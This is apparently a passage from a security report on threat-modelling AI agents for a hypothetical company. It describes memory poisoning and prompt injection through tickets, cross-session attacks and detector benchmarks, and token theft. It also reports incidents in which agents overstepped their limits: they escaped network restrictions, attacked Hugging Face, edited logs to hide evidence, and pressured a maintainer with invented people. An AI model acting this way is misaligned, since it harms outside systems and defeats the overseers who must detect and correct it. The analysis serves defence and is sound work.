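Agents can also install the poisoned package. The Nx maintainers list AI agents among the less obvious ways a package gets installed. Some victims did not use Nx at all but had an editor extension that downloaded the newest version to check the version number. If Larkfield's developers ask a coding agent to fix a build, it may install a package that nobody has reviewed.

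A tool can also change after the company has approved it. In OpenAI's example, staff review a connector that can only read data, and an update later lets it write data too. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it. A malicious update that keeps the same list of actions would pass this check, so the company also needs to know who published the update.

### Memory that outlasts the session

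Suppose the ticket agent keeps notes between sessions about how each clinic's system works. A stranger's ticket leads it to write that failed exports should go through an outside server. Staff close the ticket, and nothing happens for three weeks. Then an employee asks about another clinic's export, the harness adds the notes to the prompt, and the agent proposes sending the export through the stranger's server.

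Every identity in this request is genuine. Even with a full copy of the prompt, investigators would not discover the stranger, because it no longer contains his ticket, only the agent's own note.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes this kind of compromise as a hidden condition. The agent behaves normally until the condition is met, then follows the attacker's rule. Its behaviour depends on the model, harness, current input, environment and stored memory, so an attacker who can write only to the memory can create the condition without changing the model. Testing the model in a chat window cannot rule this out, because the test leaves out the agent's memory.

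Memory is also hard to clean. Replacing the model or reinstalling the harness leaves the notes in place, and restoring yesterday's backup may bring back a deleted note. Larkfield could make cleaning easier by recording which session wrote each note and which documents the agent had read by then. Staff could then find and delete every note that the hostile ticket could have influenced. The agent should also not be able to treat a note as permission for a sensitive action.

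Harmful material can also persist outside memory files. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes an agent that reads a secret from a settings file in one session, summarises it as ordinary prose in a weekly digest in another, and sends it out attached to a status update in a third. By then, nothing marks the text as coming from a protected source.

### A benchmark for attacks spread across sessions

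Many filters judge each message or session separately, so an attacker can try to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. One session might list files, the next read a configuration file, the third summarise the credentials in it, and the fourth send a "report" to an outside address. Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench to test whether a detector can connect the pieces before the final, harmful step.

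The benchmark covers 26 types of attack. Each scenario includes a short policy that defines violations for an agent in a particular job, such as customer support or deployment. To measure false alarms, some scenarios contain no attack, and some of these include legitimate work that looks suspicious. There are two sets of 54 scenarios. One hides the attack in other traffic, and the other includes 12 attacks reworded so that no single session reveals them.

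Azarafrooz compared three detectors:

- a judge that reads one session at a time
- a full-log detector that gives a model every incoming message from all the sessions, in order
- a memory-based detector that keeps only the 50 fragments it ranks as most important and gives those to the same model

Recall, the share of attacks detected, fell by roughly half between the first set and the second for both the judge and the full-log detector. The judge's drop is unsurprising because it reviews each session separately. The full-log detector had all the evidence, and the text fitted easily within the model's limit, but the model still missed attacks among so much other material. The memory-based detector had the highest recall on both sets, and was the only one whose recall held up on the second.

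The result is best treated as a reason to test this design further. Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, devised both the benchmark and the approach that did best. All the detectors used Claude models with untuned prompts. The hardest group had only 12 attacks, so each one detected or missed changes the recall for that group by more than eight percentage points. Azarafrooz also rules out using the scores to estimate detection rates on real traffic.

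Giving a detector the whole log may let an attacker use prompt injection against the detector itself, because messages that are harmless separately can combine into an instruction to its model.

### What the defences against stolen credentials can do

A thief who sends ten requests a second can make 9,000 requests with a token valid for 15 minutes (10 × 60 × 15) and about 78 million with one valid for 90 days (10 × 86,400 × 90). The shorter lifetime cuts the number of requests by a factor of 8,640, and often by more, because part of the 15 minutes has usually passed before anyone steals the token.

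But a thief can still do a lot of damage with 9,000 requests. One query in the Drift theft asked for up to 10,000 support cases, so a thief might need only one request to copy all of Larkfield's tickets. Larkfield should therefore also limit how many records the ticket agent can read for one task.

A short lifetime also gives little protection if the thief can renew the token. OAuth systems often issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. According to The Hacker News, the Drift attacker stole both access and refresh tokens. Even if each access token had lasted only 15 minutes, the attacker could probably have obtained new ones until somebody revoked the refresh tokens.

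An attacker who copies only a token cannot use it if it is bound to a private key, but malware on the agent's host may be able to copy the key too. Some hardware prevents this by using the key without revealing it, though malware can still use the hardware to sign requests. The attacker must then keep access to that machine, which gives Larkfield a chance to cut them off. Key-bound tokens would have protected Drift's customers only if the intruder in Drift's cloud environment could not also have used the keys.

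The most reliable way to prevent the theft of stored tokens is to avoid storing them. After the attack, the Nx maintainers stopped publishing with npm tokens and instead had npm accept new versions from a designated automated workflow. An attacker who could run that workflow might still publish a malicious version, so the maintainers also began requiring a team member's approval before changes proposed by outsiders could start any workflow.

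Attestation provides evidence of which software is running, using the same kind of fingerprint check as Bodea and colleagues' Omega system. When the ticket agent starts, a protected component, such as a security chip, signs a fingerprint of its code, and the credential service issues credentials only to versions it has approved. This would catch an attacker who had replaced the agent's program.

However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the code is the version the company approved, so a company that automatically approved the newest Nx release on the evening of 26 August would have approved the malware. The check also covers the software only at the moment it is measured, so it misses a later takeover. An agent's memory is even harder to verify this way, because it changes with every session and so has no approved fingerprint to match.

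Isolation limits what a compromised agent can reach. If a coding agent runs in a container with one repository and no personal credentials, malware like the Nx script will find little to steal. Blocking unknown outside addresses also helps, but it would not have been enough against this attack, because the stolen data went to GitHub, which most developers need to reach. Larkfield would also have to control which GitHub accounts and repositories the container could write to.

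A credential broker stores credentials and issues short-lived tokens. It can keep secrets out of the text the model sees, so a misled model cannot print them in a reply. This does not stop malware on the host, which can request a token just as the harness does. OpenAI adds that a broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

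### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

When Larkfield's staff discover that the ticket agent is compromised, stopping its process may not end the incident. The agent may have already obtained a token for contacting the deployment agent, and anyone with a copy can still use it. The deployment agent may also be halfway through a change that the ticket agent requested.

Revoking the credentials without stopping the agent is also incomplete, because the harness can keep editing local files or send out documents it has already fetched. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. Another advantage of short token lifetimes is that they shorten this period.

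Stolen credentials can keep working after the visible leak is removed, as the Nx attack showed. GitHub removed the repositories that contained the stolen secrets. More than 24 hours later, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid, and almost 80% were valid the following evening. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Before then, on 28 August, the attackers used some of the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid.

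Many victims probably did not know they had anything to revoke. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said this was their first indication that the attack had affected them.

Larkfield therefore needs to stop the agent, block new tokens, revoke those already issued, cancel work the agent has passed on, and check what changed, all at the same time. Staff may hesitate to revoke a credential that other programs share, which is another reason to give each agent its own. OpenAI recommends practising the response, including a drill with a compromised tool, before giving agents broad autonomy.

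### How compromise spreads between agents

One compromised agent can send harmful instructions to others that trust its messages, and they may pass the instructions on. Whether this dies out or grows depends on how many further agents each one compromises on average. Suppose Larkfield now runs many ticket agents and many deployment agents, with these invented averages:

| | New ticket agents compromised | New deployment agents compromised |
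|---|---|---|
| By each compromised ticket agent | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| By each compromised deployment agent | 2 | 0.2 |

If ticket agents could compromise only each other, the attack would die out, because each would compromise only 0.5 others on average. It would also die out among deployment agents alone, where each compromises 0.2 others. The danger comes from messages between the two groups. Each compromised ticket agent directly compromises 0.3 deployment agents, which becomes 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.375 once those have compromised others of their own kind. These then compromise 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 ticket agents. Including the 0.5 it compromises directly, each ticket agent leads to 1.25 more, so the attack grows.

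If better checks on messages to the deployment agents reduced the 0.3 to 0.05, the total would fall to 0.625 and the attack would die out. Larkfield would not need to make either kind of agent better at resisting attacks from its own kind.

Matsuoka makes the same point with the spectral radius, the factor by which the number of compromised agents eventually multiplies in each round. In his example it is 1.092, even though neither group could sustain the spread alone. Isolation and controls on persistent memory together reduce it to 0.381. For the Larkfield numbers it falls from about 1.14 to 0.70. His inputs are assumptions too, so his example shows how compromise can spread but is not evidence of how fast it does.

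The experiments Matsuoka reviews provide evidence for different parts of the process. In some, hostile text persisted and spread through agents' configuration files, messages and retrieved documents. In another, a worm driven by a language model planned its own break-ins and copied itself across different kinds of laboratory machines. Success rates were often high, but he does not assume that a rate measured in one set-up would apply in another. A company with different tools, permissions and message checks could see much more or much less spread.

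Matsuoka also looked for a real case of a larger attack, in which many agents carry a dormant rule, a later message activates it, and the agents then destroy data and its backups. He reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found that several parts of this attack had occurred separately in real incidents, including worms that spread through software packages, but he found no public record of all of them occurring together.

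The rule could be in the agent from the start, enter its memory later, or arrive from another agent, so a company has to block all three routes to prevent such an attack. Scanning the model covers only part of the first. Whichever route the rule took, a company can limit the damage with permissions that the affected systems enforce and backups that no agent's credentials can alter. Larkfield's deployment agent can edit settings on production systems. If those settings include the backup schedule, an attacker who controls the agent could switch off the backups before deleting anything.

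## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

Larkfield's deployment agent could also switch off the backups with no attacker involved. Suppose an engineer asks it to install an update, the update fails because the disk is full, and the agent turns off the nightly backup to free space. Under Premise 3 of the restricted threat model, an agent acts for the person whose name it bears. Here the agent is working on the task the engineer set, but she never wanted to leave the clinics' data without a backup.

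### Error, overreach and conflicting goals

The agent could have done this for at least three reasons:

- It made an honest error, mistaking the backup for one that belonged to a retired server.
- It overreached. It identified the backup correctly and switched it off anyway, because the update would not install otherwise.
- It had a goal at odds with the engineer's, such as making sure that nobody could reverse its changes.

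The production log would look the same each time. It would show that the agent used its own valid credential under its correct name, that its permissions covered the setting, and that the delegation chain led back to the engineer. Strong authentication would confirm all of this but would not show why the agent changed the setting.

The remedies differ, though. A clearer label on the backup would prevent the error, but it would not stop an agent that already knew what the backup was for. Larkfield would have to remove backup settings from that agent's permissions. An agent with goals of its own might look for a way around that restriction, so Larkfield should probably stop using that model.

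To tell these cases apart, investigators need evidence of what the agent had worked out before it acted. The best available evidence is usually the reasoning the model writes as it works, although this may be incomplete.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar distinction in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026, the list contained 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores separately how far each agent knowingly exceeded its scope and what the agent did to avoid detection. In 25 cases, the agent both knowingly exceeded its scope and tried to avoid detection. Concealment is weak evidence of a conflicting goal, because an agent may also hide a shortcut it took to finish its assigned task.

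The list can't show whose agents overreach most, because a developer that publishes more will have more entries. Twenty-one of the cases come from Anthropic's own system cards.

### A model in internal use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of it. In an internal evaluation during this time, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible.

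OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions for participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. The design had, in effect, relied on an agent stopping when something blocked it.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. This also bears on premise 5, that staff can undo harm in time. The model revealed only a useful training method, but if the model had posted a customer list, closing the page would have been just as ineffective.

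Another example is closer to ordinary work on a company network. After adding safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. It had no good reason to do either, but a log of those attempts could accurately record that it was working for that user.

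OpenAI paused access to the model after the original failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company reported no further serious circumvention.

### Tests and training runs that reached real systems

The other accounts from July and August 2026 concern tests and training runs, in which developers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. These accounts are weak evidence of how often an office agent will overreach, but they show what some current models can do when they overreach.

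The largest case ended in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the behaviour behind it appeared in May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, and it tried to reach the files through an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents soon began leaving messages for one another on the same service. They used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages, so they did not need to break in.

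In July, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had assumed that agents without a direct internet connection would stay offline and that agents on separate tasks would not cooperate.

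METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they believed were impossible.

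That evidence suggests the attack was mostly overreach. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face expressed a similar view, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The classification isn't perfect, however, because many agents also joined to help other agents without being asked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the machines connected, and neither company had checked.

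The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs, but never stopped. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and the package ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The Mythos 5 case is therefore closer to a mistake about the situation, while Opus 4.7 overreached after identifying the systems as real.

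In August, AISI's *Incident Report* described tests in which the institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because models with safety training had not previously seemed to need such instructions. It ran one challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

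In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### What an agent has to lose

Larkfield can't dismiss or prosecute an agent as it could an employee. It can shut the agent down or revoke its access, but these measures deter misconduct only if the prospect of them changes what the agent does.

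The ExploitGym agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer by a forbidden method. Many tried to avoid this penalty by looking for ways to hide the evidence. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the rest, so the threat of failure would have little effect on them.

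Retraining is perhaps the closest equivalent to a sanction, since it can make a behaviour less common, but it can also make it more common. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that such attempts increased during one of the training runs used to produce the main model in the attack. Larkfield probably couldn't retrain its provider's model. The company could discipline the engineer who asked for the update, but she had no reason to expect the agent to touch the backups.

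### Good records, read too late

Investigators could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept detailed records outside the agents' containers. Some agents edited or deleted local logs, but METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts stored separately, which included the agents' written reasoning. It also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators could work out which agent had written what.

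To check how complete the records were, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, though all the ones METR found were small experiments. The work took six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits, and METR had to rely heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

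In all three cases, staff recognised what was happening only after it had begun:

| Case | Harmful activity began | Staff linked it to their agents | What led them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | An internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI: open-source project | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data transfers |

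AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July revealed a serious compromise of the package service, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

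Correctly tracing the strange activity to a hacking test may even have reassured the responders, since an unknown intruder would be more alarming.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Under its new procedure, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue if developers had applied it.

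### Whether to list the agent as an adversary

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what people want from it. The evidence for this view is that Anthropic's prompt was false and its newest model stopped without being told to.

OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned but describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier caused by an unusual combination of conditions. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked infrastructure outside their task less than 1% as often when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions from its coding product. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in attributing the problem mainly to unusual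 test conditions.

If they are right, Larkfield should concentrate on configuration. It should give its agents accurate instructions, close unintended network routes, keep the provider's safeguards on, and let agents report when they cannot finish a task.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could themselves be a threat. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. However, METR thought that sustaining one against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed. One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot.

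AISI similarly concludes from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. For Larkfield, this would mean not counting an instruction in a prompt as a control. The affected systems would have to enforce the limits, and Larkfield would have to deny the agent access to its own logs and to credentials its task does not require.

Better configuration would have prevented some of these events, but probably not all. OpenAI's long-running model had a clear instruction to post only to Slack. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the systems were real, and some of AISI's agents overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Impossible tasks are also common outside hacking tests. Larkfield's staff will sometimes ask for a report from a file that the agent cannot open, much like the spreadsheet task in May.

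The six runs among Anthropic's 141,006 don't measure how often the model overreaches when it has a route to a real system, because most of the runs may never have given it one. None of these accounts measures how often agents overreach in everyday office work either.

Larkfield can list the agent as an adversary without deciding whether it has goals of its own, because the threat model only needs to describe what the agent could do. Listing it this way could also affect how staff respond to an alert, since it gives them a reason to stop the agent before looking for the fault. If they regard it as a misconfigured tool, they may leave it running while they investigate.

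## Choosing a threat model by what the agent can do

How much harm an agent does before staff stop it depends on what it is able to do in the meantime. Under premise 5 of the restricted threat model, harm shows in the records and staff can undo it in time. This is true of a particular kind of harm only if

D + R < W

- D is the time until somebody notices the harm.
- R is the time staff then need to respond.
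- W is how long they can still reverse it at an acceptable cost.

### A wrong wiki edit, a payment and a leaked file

For a wrong edit to Larkfield's wiki, W is long, because the page history keeps the old version and anyone can restore it. D is harder to predict, and the best evidence comes from Wikipedia. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) cites earlier research in which volunteers repaired most vandalism within minutes and caught 92% of hoax articles within a day, but 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that about 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes.

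Less obvious errors can last much longer. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations of retracted papers and found that 278 (32.9%) were still uncorrected. Larkfield's wiki has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, so a plausible but wrong server address could stay there for months. Restoring the page also wouldn't undo what an employee or agent had done after reading it.

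For a payment, W is short because the recipient can move the money on. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) helps fraud victims freeze transfers between US accounts. In 2025, it handled 3,574 incidents and froze $507.0 million of the $833.0 million lost, or 61%, according to its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Larkfield should not expect to recover 61% of any wrong payment, because the figure covers only reported cases that met the FBI's criteria. If Larkfield checks its bank statements monthly, a wrong payment will wait about two weeks on average before anyone looks at it.

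For a leaked customer file, W is practically zero, since nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Detection is also slow. The 602 breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days before detection for intrusions investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The two studies cover different incidents, and a few very long cases can raise a mean far above a median. Even 14 days is much too long when an agent can send out a file in seconds.

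A quick response may still reduce the cost of a leak. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average cost of $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million for shorter ones, but the Ponemon Institute's caveat that worse incidents take longer also applies here.

Slow detection also weakens the records that premise 5 relies on. Kutscher reports that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time such a company looked for the names in its log, the entries from the break-in would be gone.

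### Actions that are harmless one at a time

Most of what agents do appears to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call if the calls were independent (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Real calls aren't independent, because the rate depends on what the agent does. An agent that emails customers makes many irreversible calls and a search assistant makes none, so the average is little help in judging either.

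Anthropic also had to classify each call in isolation, so the study could not detect harm that comes from a sequence of calls. Suppose the deployment agent switches off the nightly backup and, a week later, deletes a clinic's old appointments. Staff could reverse either action alone, by switching the backup on again or restoring the appointments from it, but together the two actions lose a week of the clinic's data.

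### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI's August 2026 guide to agent security offers three measures for assessing a deployment quickly, alongside ordinary threat modelling:

- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent can read, change or contact, including the places it can send data to.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that enforced controls still leave possible.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

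The ticket agent shows why the last measure is useful. The most it can complete through the code repository is a bad proposal, because an engineer decides whether to accept it. But it can complete a change to a production system through Larkfield's original message service, because the deployment agent acts on its messages and nobody else has to agree. The deployment agent's model does make a decision in a sense, but not an independent one, because it relies on the ticket agent's messages.

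An approval limits only the action it covers. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The agent has still read the sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route. Even if Larkfield's staff approved every reply to a customer, the ticket agent could still copy a patient's details into a proposed code change. Larkfield therefore has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

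### What STRIDE and expected loss add

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that OpenAI also recommends, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It works well on the message service. Senders write their own names, which allows spoofing. Messages are unencrypted, which allows disclosure, and the log is weak enough that an employee can deny having made a request. OpenAI's measures could miss all of these threats because they start from what the agent can do and don't cover who can make it do so.

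STRIDE is less helpful when an agent misuses its own valid credential. An analyst could list the disabled backup under denial of service, but nothing in the checklist would prompt her to think of it. The checklist also doesn't rank threats by their consequences, so a forged name counts as spoofing whether it's on a wiki search or a production change.

An expected-loss estimate does rank them, by multiplying the probability of each kind of incident by its cost and adding up the results. Suppose the ticket agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $200,000 leak, and the deployment agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 million loss of data. The expected loss is $20,000 a year in both cases, but Larkfield could survive the leak and might not survive the loss of data. The estimate also depends on the 0.1% figure, which is a guess. If the true figure is 1%, the deployment agent's expected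 loss is $200,000 a year, and Larkfield could not determine from published evidence which figure is right.

OpenAI's measures avoid this problem by leaving out probability, but they then miss how small losses add up. An agent that sends one ticket a day to the wrong team costs Larkfield about $12,500 over 250 working days, at $50 per ticket, yet its maximum completed effect is one misplaced ticket. Expected loss is the better method for frequent small mistakes, because the company can count them. For rare and severe harm, the maximum completed effect is a safer basis for deciding which controls an agent needs, and STRIDE can then help find gaps in those controls.

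### Three deployments at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield adds a third agent, a wiki search assistant. It answers employees' questions from the staff handbook, a part of the wiki where nobody pastes text from tickets. Every employee may read the whole handbook, which contains no passwords or customer data. The assistant can't write to any system, and it shows its answers as plain text, so an answer can't send data out by loading an image, as happened in EchoLeak.

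For each agent, the table lists the worst effect it could cause if Larkfield added no further controls, and the minimum controls needed to counter the adversaries it faces.

| | Wiki search assistant | Ticket agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what it reads | Employees | Employees, anyone who files a ticket, authors of outside code | Engineers, software suppliers, the ticket agent and, through it, anyone who files a ticket |
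| Worst completed effect | A wrong answer, or a leak of the handbook | Customer data sent outside, or a harmful production change through the deployment agent | Loss of every clinic's data and the backups |
| Adversaries to count | Careless employees, intruders, suppliers, the agent itself | The same, plus outsiders who write text, malicious employees and administrators, and other agents | All eight classes |
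| Identity | Any traceable name | A workload identity and the name of the employee it acts for | A workload identity and the full delegation chain |
| Authentication | None beyond access to the network | Single sign-on for the employee, and a token bound to the agent's key | Certificates checked by both sides, and a token for one specific change |
| Encryption | Only on the connection to the model provider | On every connection | On every connection |
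| Approval | None | A person approves code changes and new destinations for data | A second engineer approves deletions, new destinations and changes to backups |

The wiki assistant still needs some protection from supply-chain attacks, because a poisoned software package could take over the assistant's machine. Anthropic follows the principle that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing. Larkfield could keep the key for its model provider in a separate proxy, which adds it to each request after the request leaves the assistant's machine.

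Requiring approval does not limit what the ticket agent can read, so Larkfield should also let it open only the records of the clinic that the ticket concerns. Larkfield also needs backups that the deployment agent's credentials cannot alter. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage, so an intruder who took over this agent would probably look for the backups. With these controls, the most the deployment agent could do without another person's approval is install a faulty update or change an ordinary setting, and staff can usually reverse either.

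A stricter option is not to run the deployment agent at all. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, six national agencies jointly advise that companies should ideally use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If Larkfield followed that advice, it would keep only the wiki assistant.

### Four conditions for using the restricted model

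The wiki assistant is the only one of the three for which the restricted model is good enough. It meets four conditions, each of which removes a reason for stronger controls:

1. **It reads no text from outsiders.** A stranger therefore has no way to put instructions in front of the model.
2. **It holds no data that some of its users may not see.** Everybody gets the same answers, so nobody gains access by using a colleague's name.
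3. **Its effects are small and reversible.** No leak is reversible, so this also requires that a leak of everything the assistant can read would do little harm.
4. **No reusable credential crosses the network in readable form.** Someone who copies the traffic gets some handbook pages and cannot use them to enter another system.

The other conditions are still needed even though the third limits the harm, because it is easy to judge an effect as small by looking only at what the agent does itself. If a stranger could write to the handbook, the assistant might tell an employee to send a clinic's export to a new address. The assistant would only have given a wrong answer, but the employee could leak the data by acting on it. The first condition covers such harm when the cause is hostile. An honest error in the handbook could have the same result, so staff should not change a production system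 on the assistant's word alone.

The fourth condition matters even on a network that seems private. Kutscher describes espionage groups that took over network devices and used their built-in traffic capture to collect unencrypted credentials. If the wiki required a password or token for each search, Larkfield would have to encrypt the connection between the assistant and the wiki or run both on one machine.

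These conditions are stricter than the Rule of Two in Meta's *Practical AI agent security*, which allows an agent to have any two of three risky properties. An agent that takes requests only from engineers and edits production systems could satisfy Meta's rule because it reads no untrusted text. It would rightly fail the third condition here, because without strong authentication an intruder could send it a request under an engineer's name. Meta designed its rule to limit the damage from prompt injection, and a company that follows it still needs to authenticate requests.

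One agent deployed at Anthropic comes close to meeting the conditions. During production incidents, it reads the logs, runs a Slack channel for the responders, and drafts a report afterwards. Anthropic assessed the untrusted content it reads, the actions it can take, its blast radius and how well staff can observe it. The worst outcome the company could construct was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. Because the channel is restricted, the agent fails the second condition and needs at least authenticated users.

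Anthropic counted the logs as trusted because they are its own. Larkfield should be more careful, because logs often record what outsiders type, such as the username in a failed login, and an attacker could put an instruction for the agent there.

### How one connector breaks all four conditions

Suppose employees ask for the wiki assistant to manage their calendars too. Larkfield adds a calendar connector, and none of the conditions hold any longer:

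- Outsiders can send invitations, so their text reaches the model.
- Calendars contain private appointments, so it now matters who is asking.
- The assistant can edit an invitation, which can send information to anyone invited. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which an agent without email access relays a message through the description of a calendar invitation.
- The assistant needs a token for each employee's calendar, and an intruder could copy the tokens from an unencrypted network.

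Smaller additions can break a single condition. Indexing old tickets would bring in text written by outsiders, and adding a folder of salary reviews would bring in data that some users aren't allowed to see.

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. A change of model should also prompt a review. In November 2025, Anthropic moved its incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

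The agent had always been able to contact the second agent, but the older model had never done so. A review therefore has to count everything an agent can reach through other agents, including routes the current model doesn't use. The episode also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim, in the same guide, that the agent-specific risk is near zero if an agent reads no untrusted content, since nobody had attacked this agent. The harm stayed small because a person had to review the code.

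The threat model also needs review when new people start using the agent or writing what it reads. If Larkfield lets contractors edit the handbook, it has to reconsider whether they count as outsiders.

A company can also lose a control without deciding to. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many were probably still watching. But if Larkfield's threat model assumed that a person approved each action, it would have become wrong for many sessions even though the agent's tools and data hadn't changed. Users can't remove an approval in this way if the affected system enforces it.

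### Strong identity through a shared platform

The strongest practical objection to these controls is that staff will avoid them. If connecting an agent properly takes three weeks of forms, an employee may run one on her laptop with her own password. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives, and Anthropic notes that a company has no records from agents run this way and usually no way to switch them off. Larkfield could then be worse off than under the restricted model, which at least produces a log.

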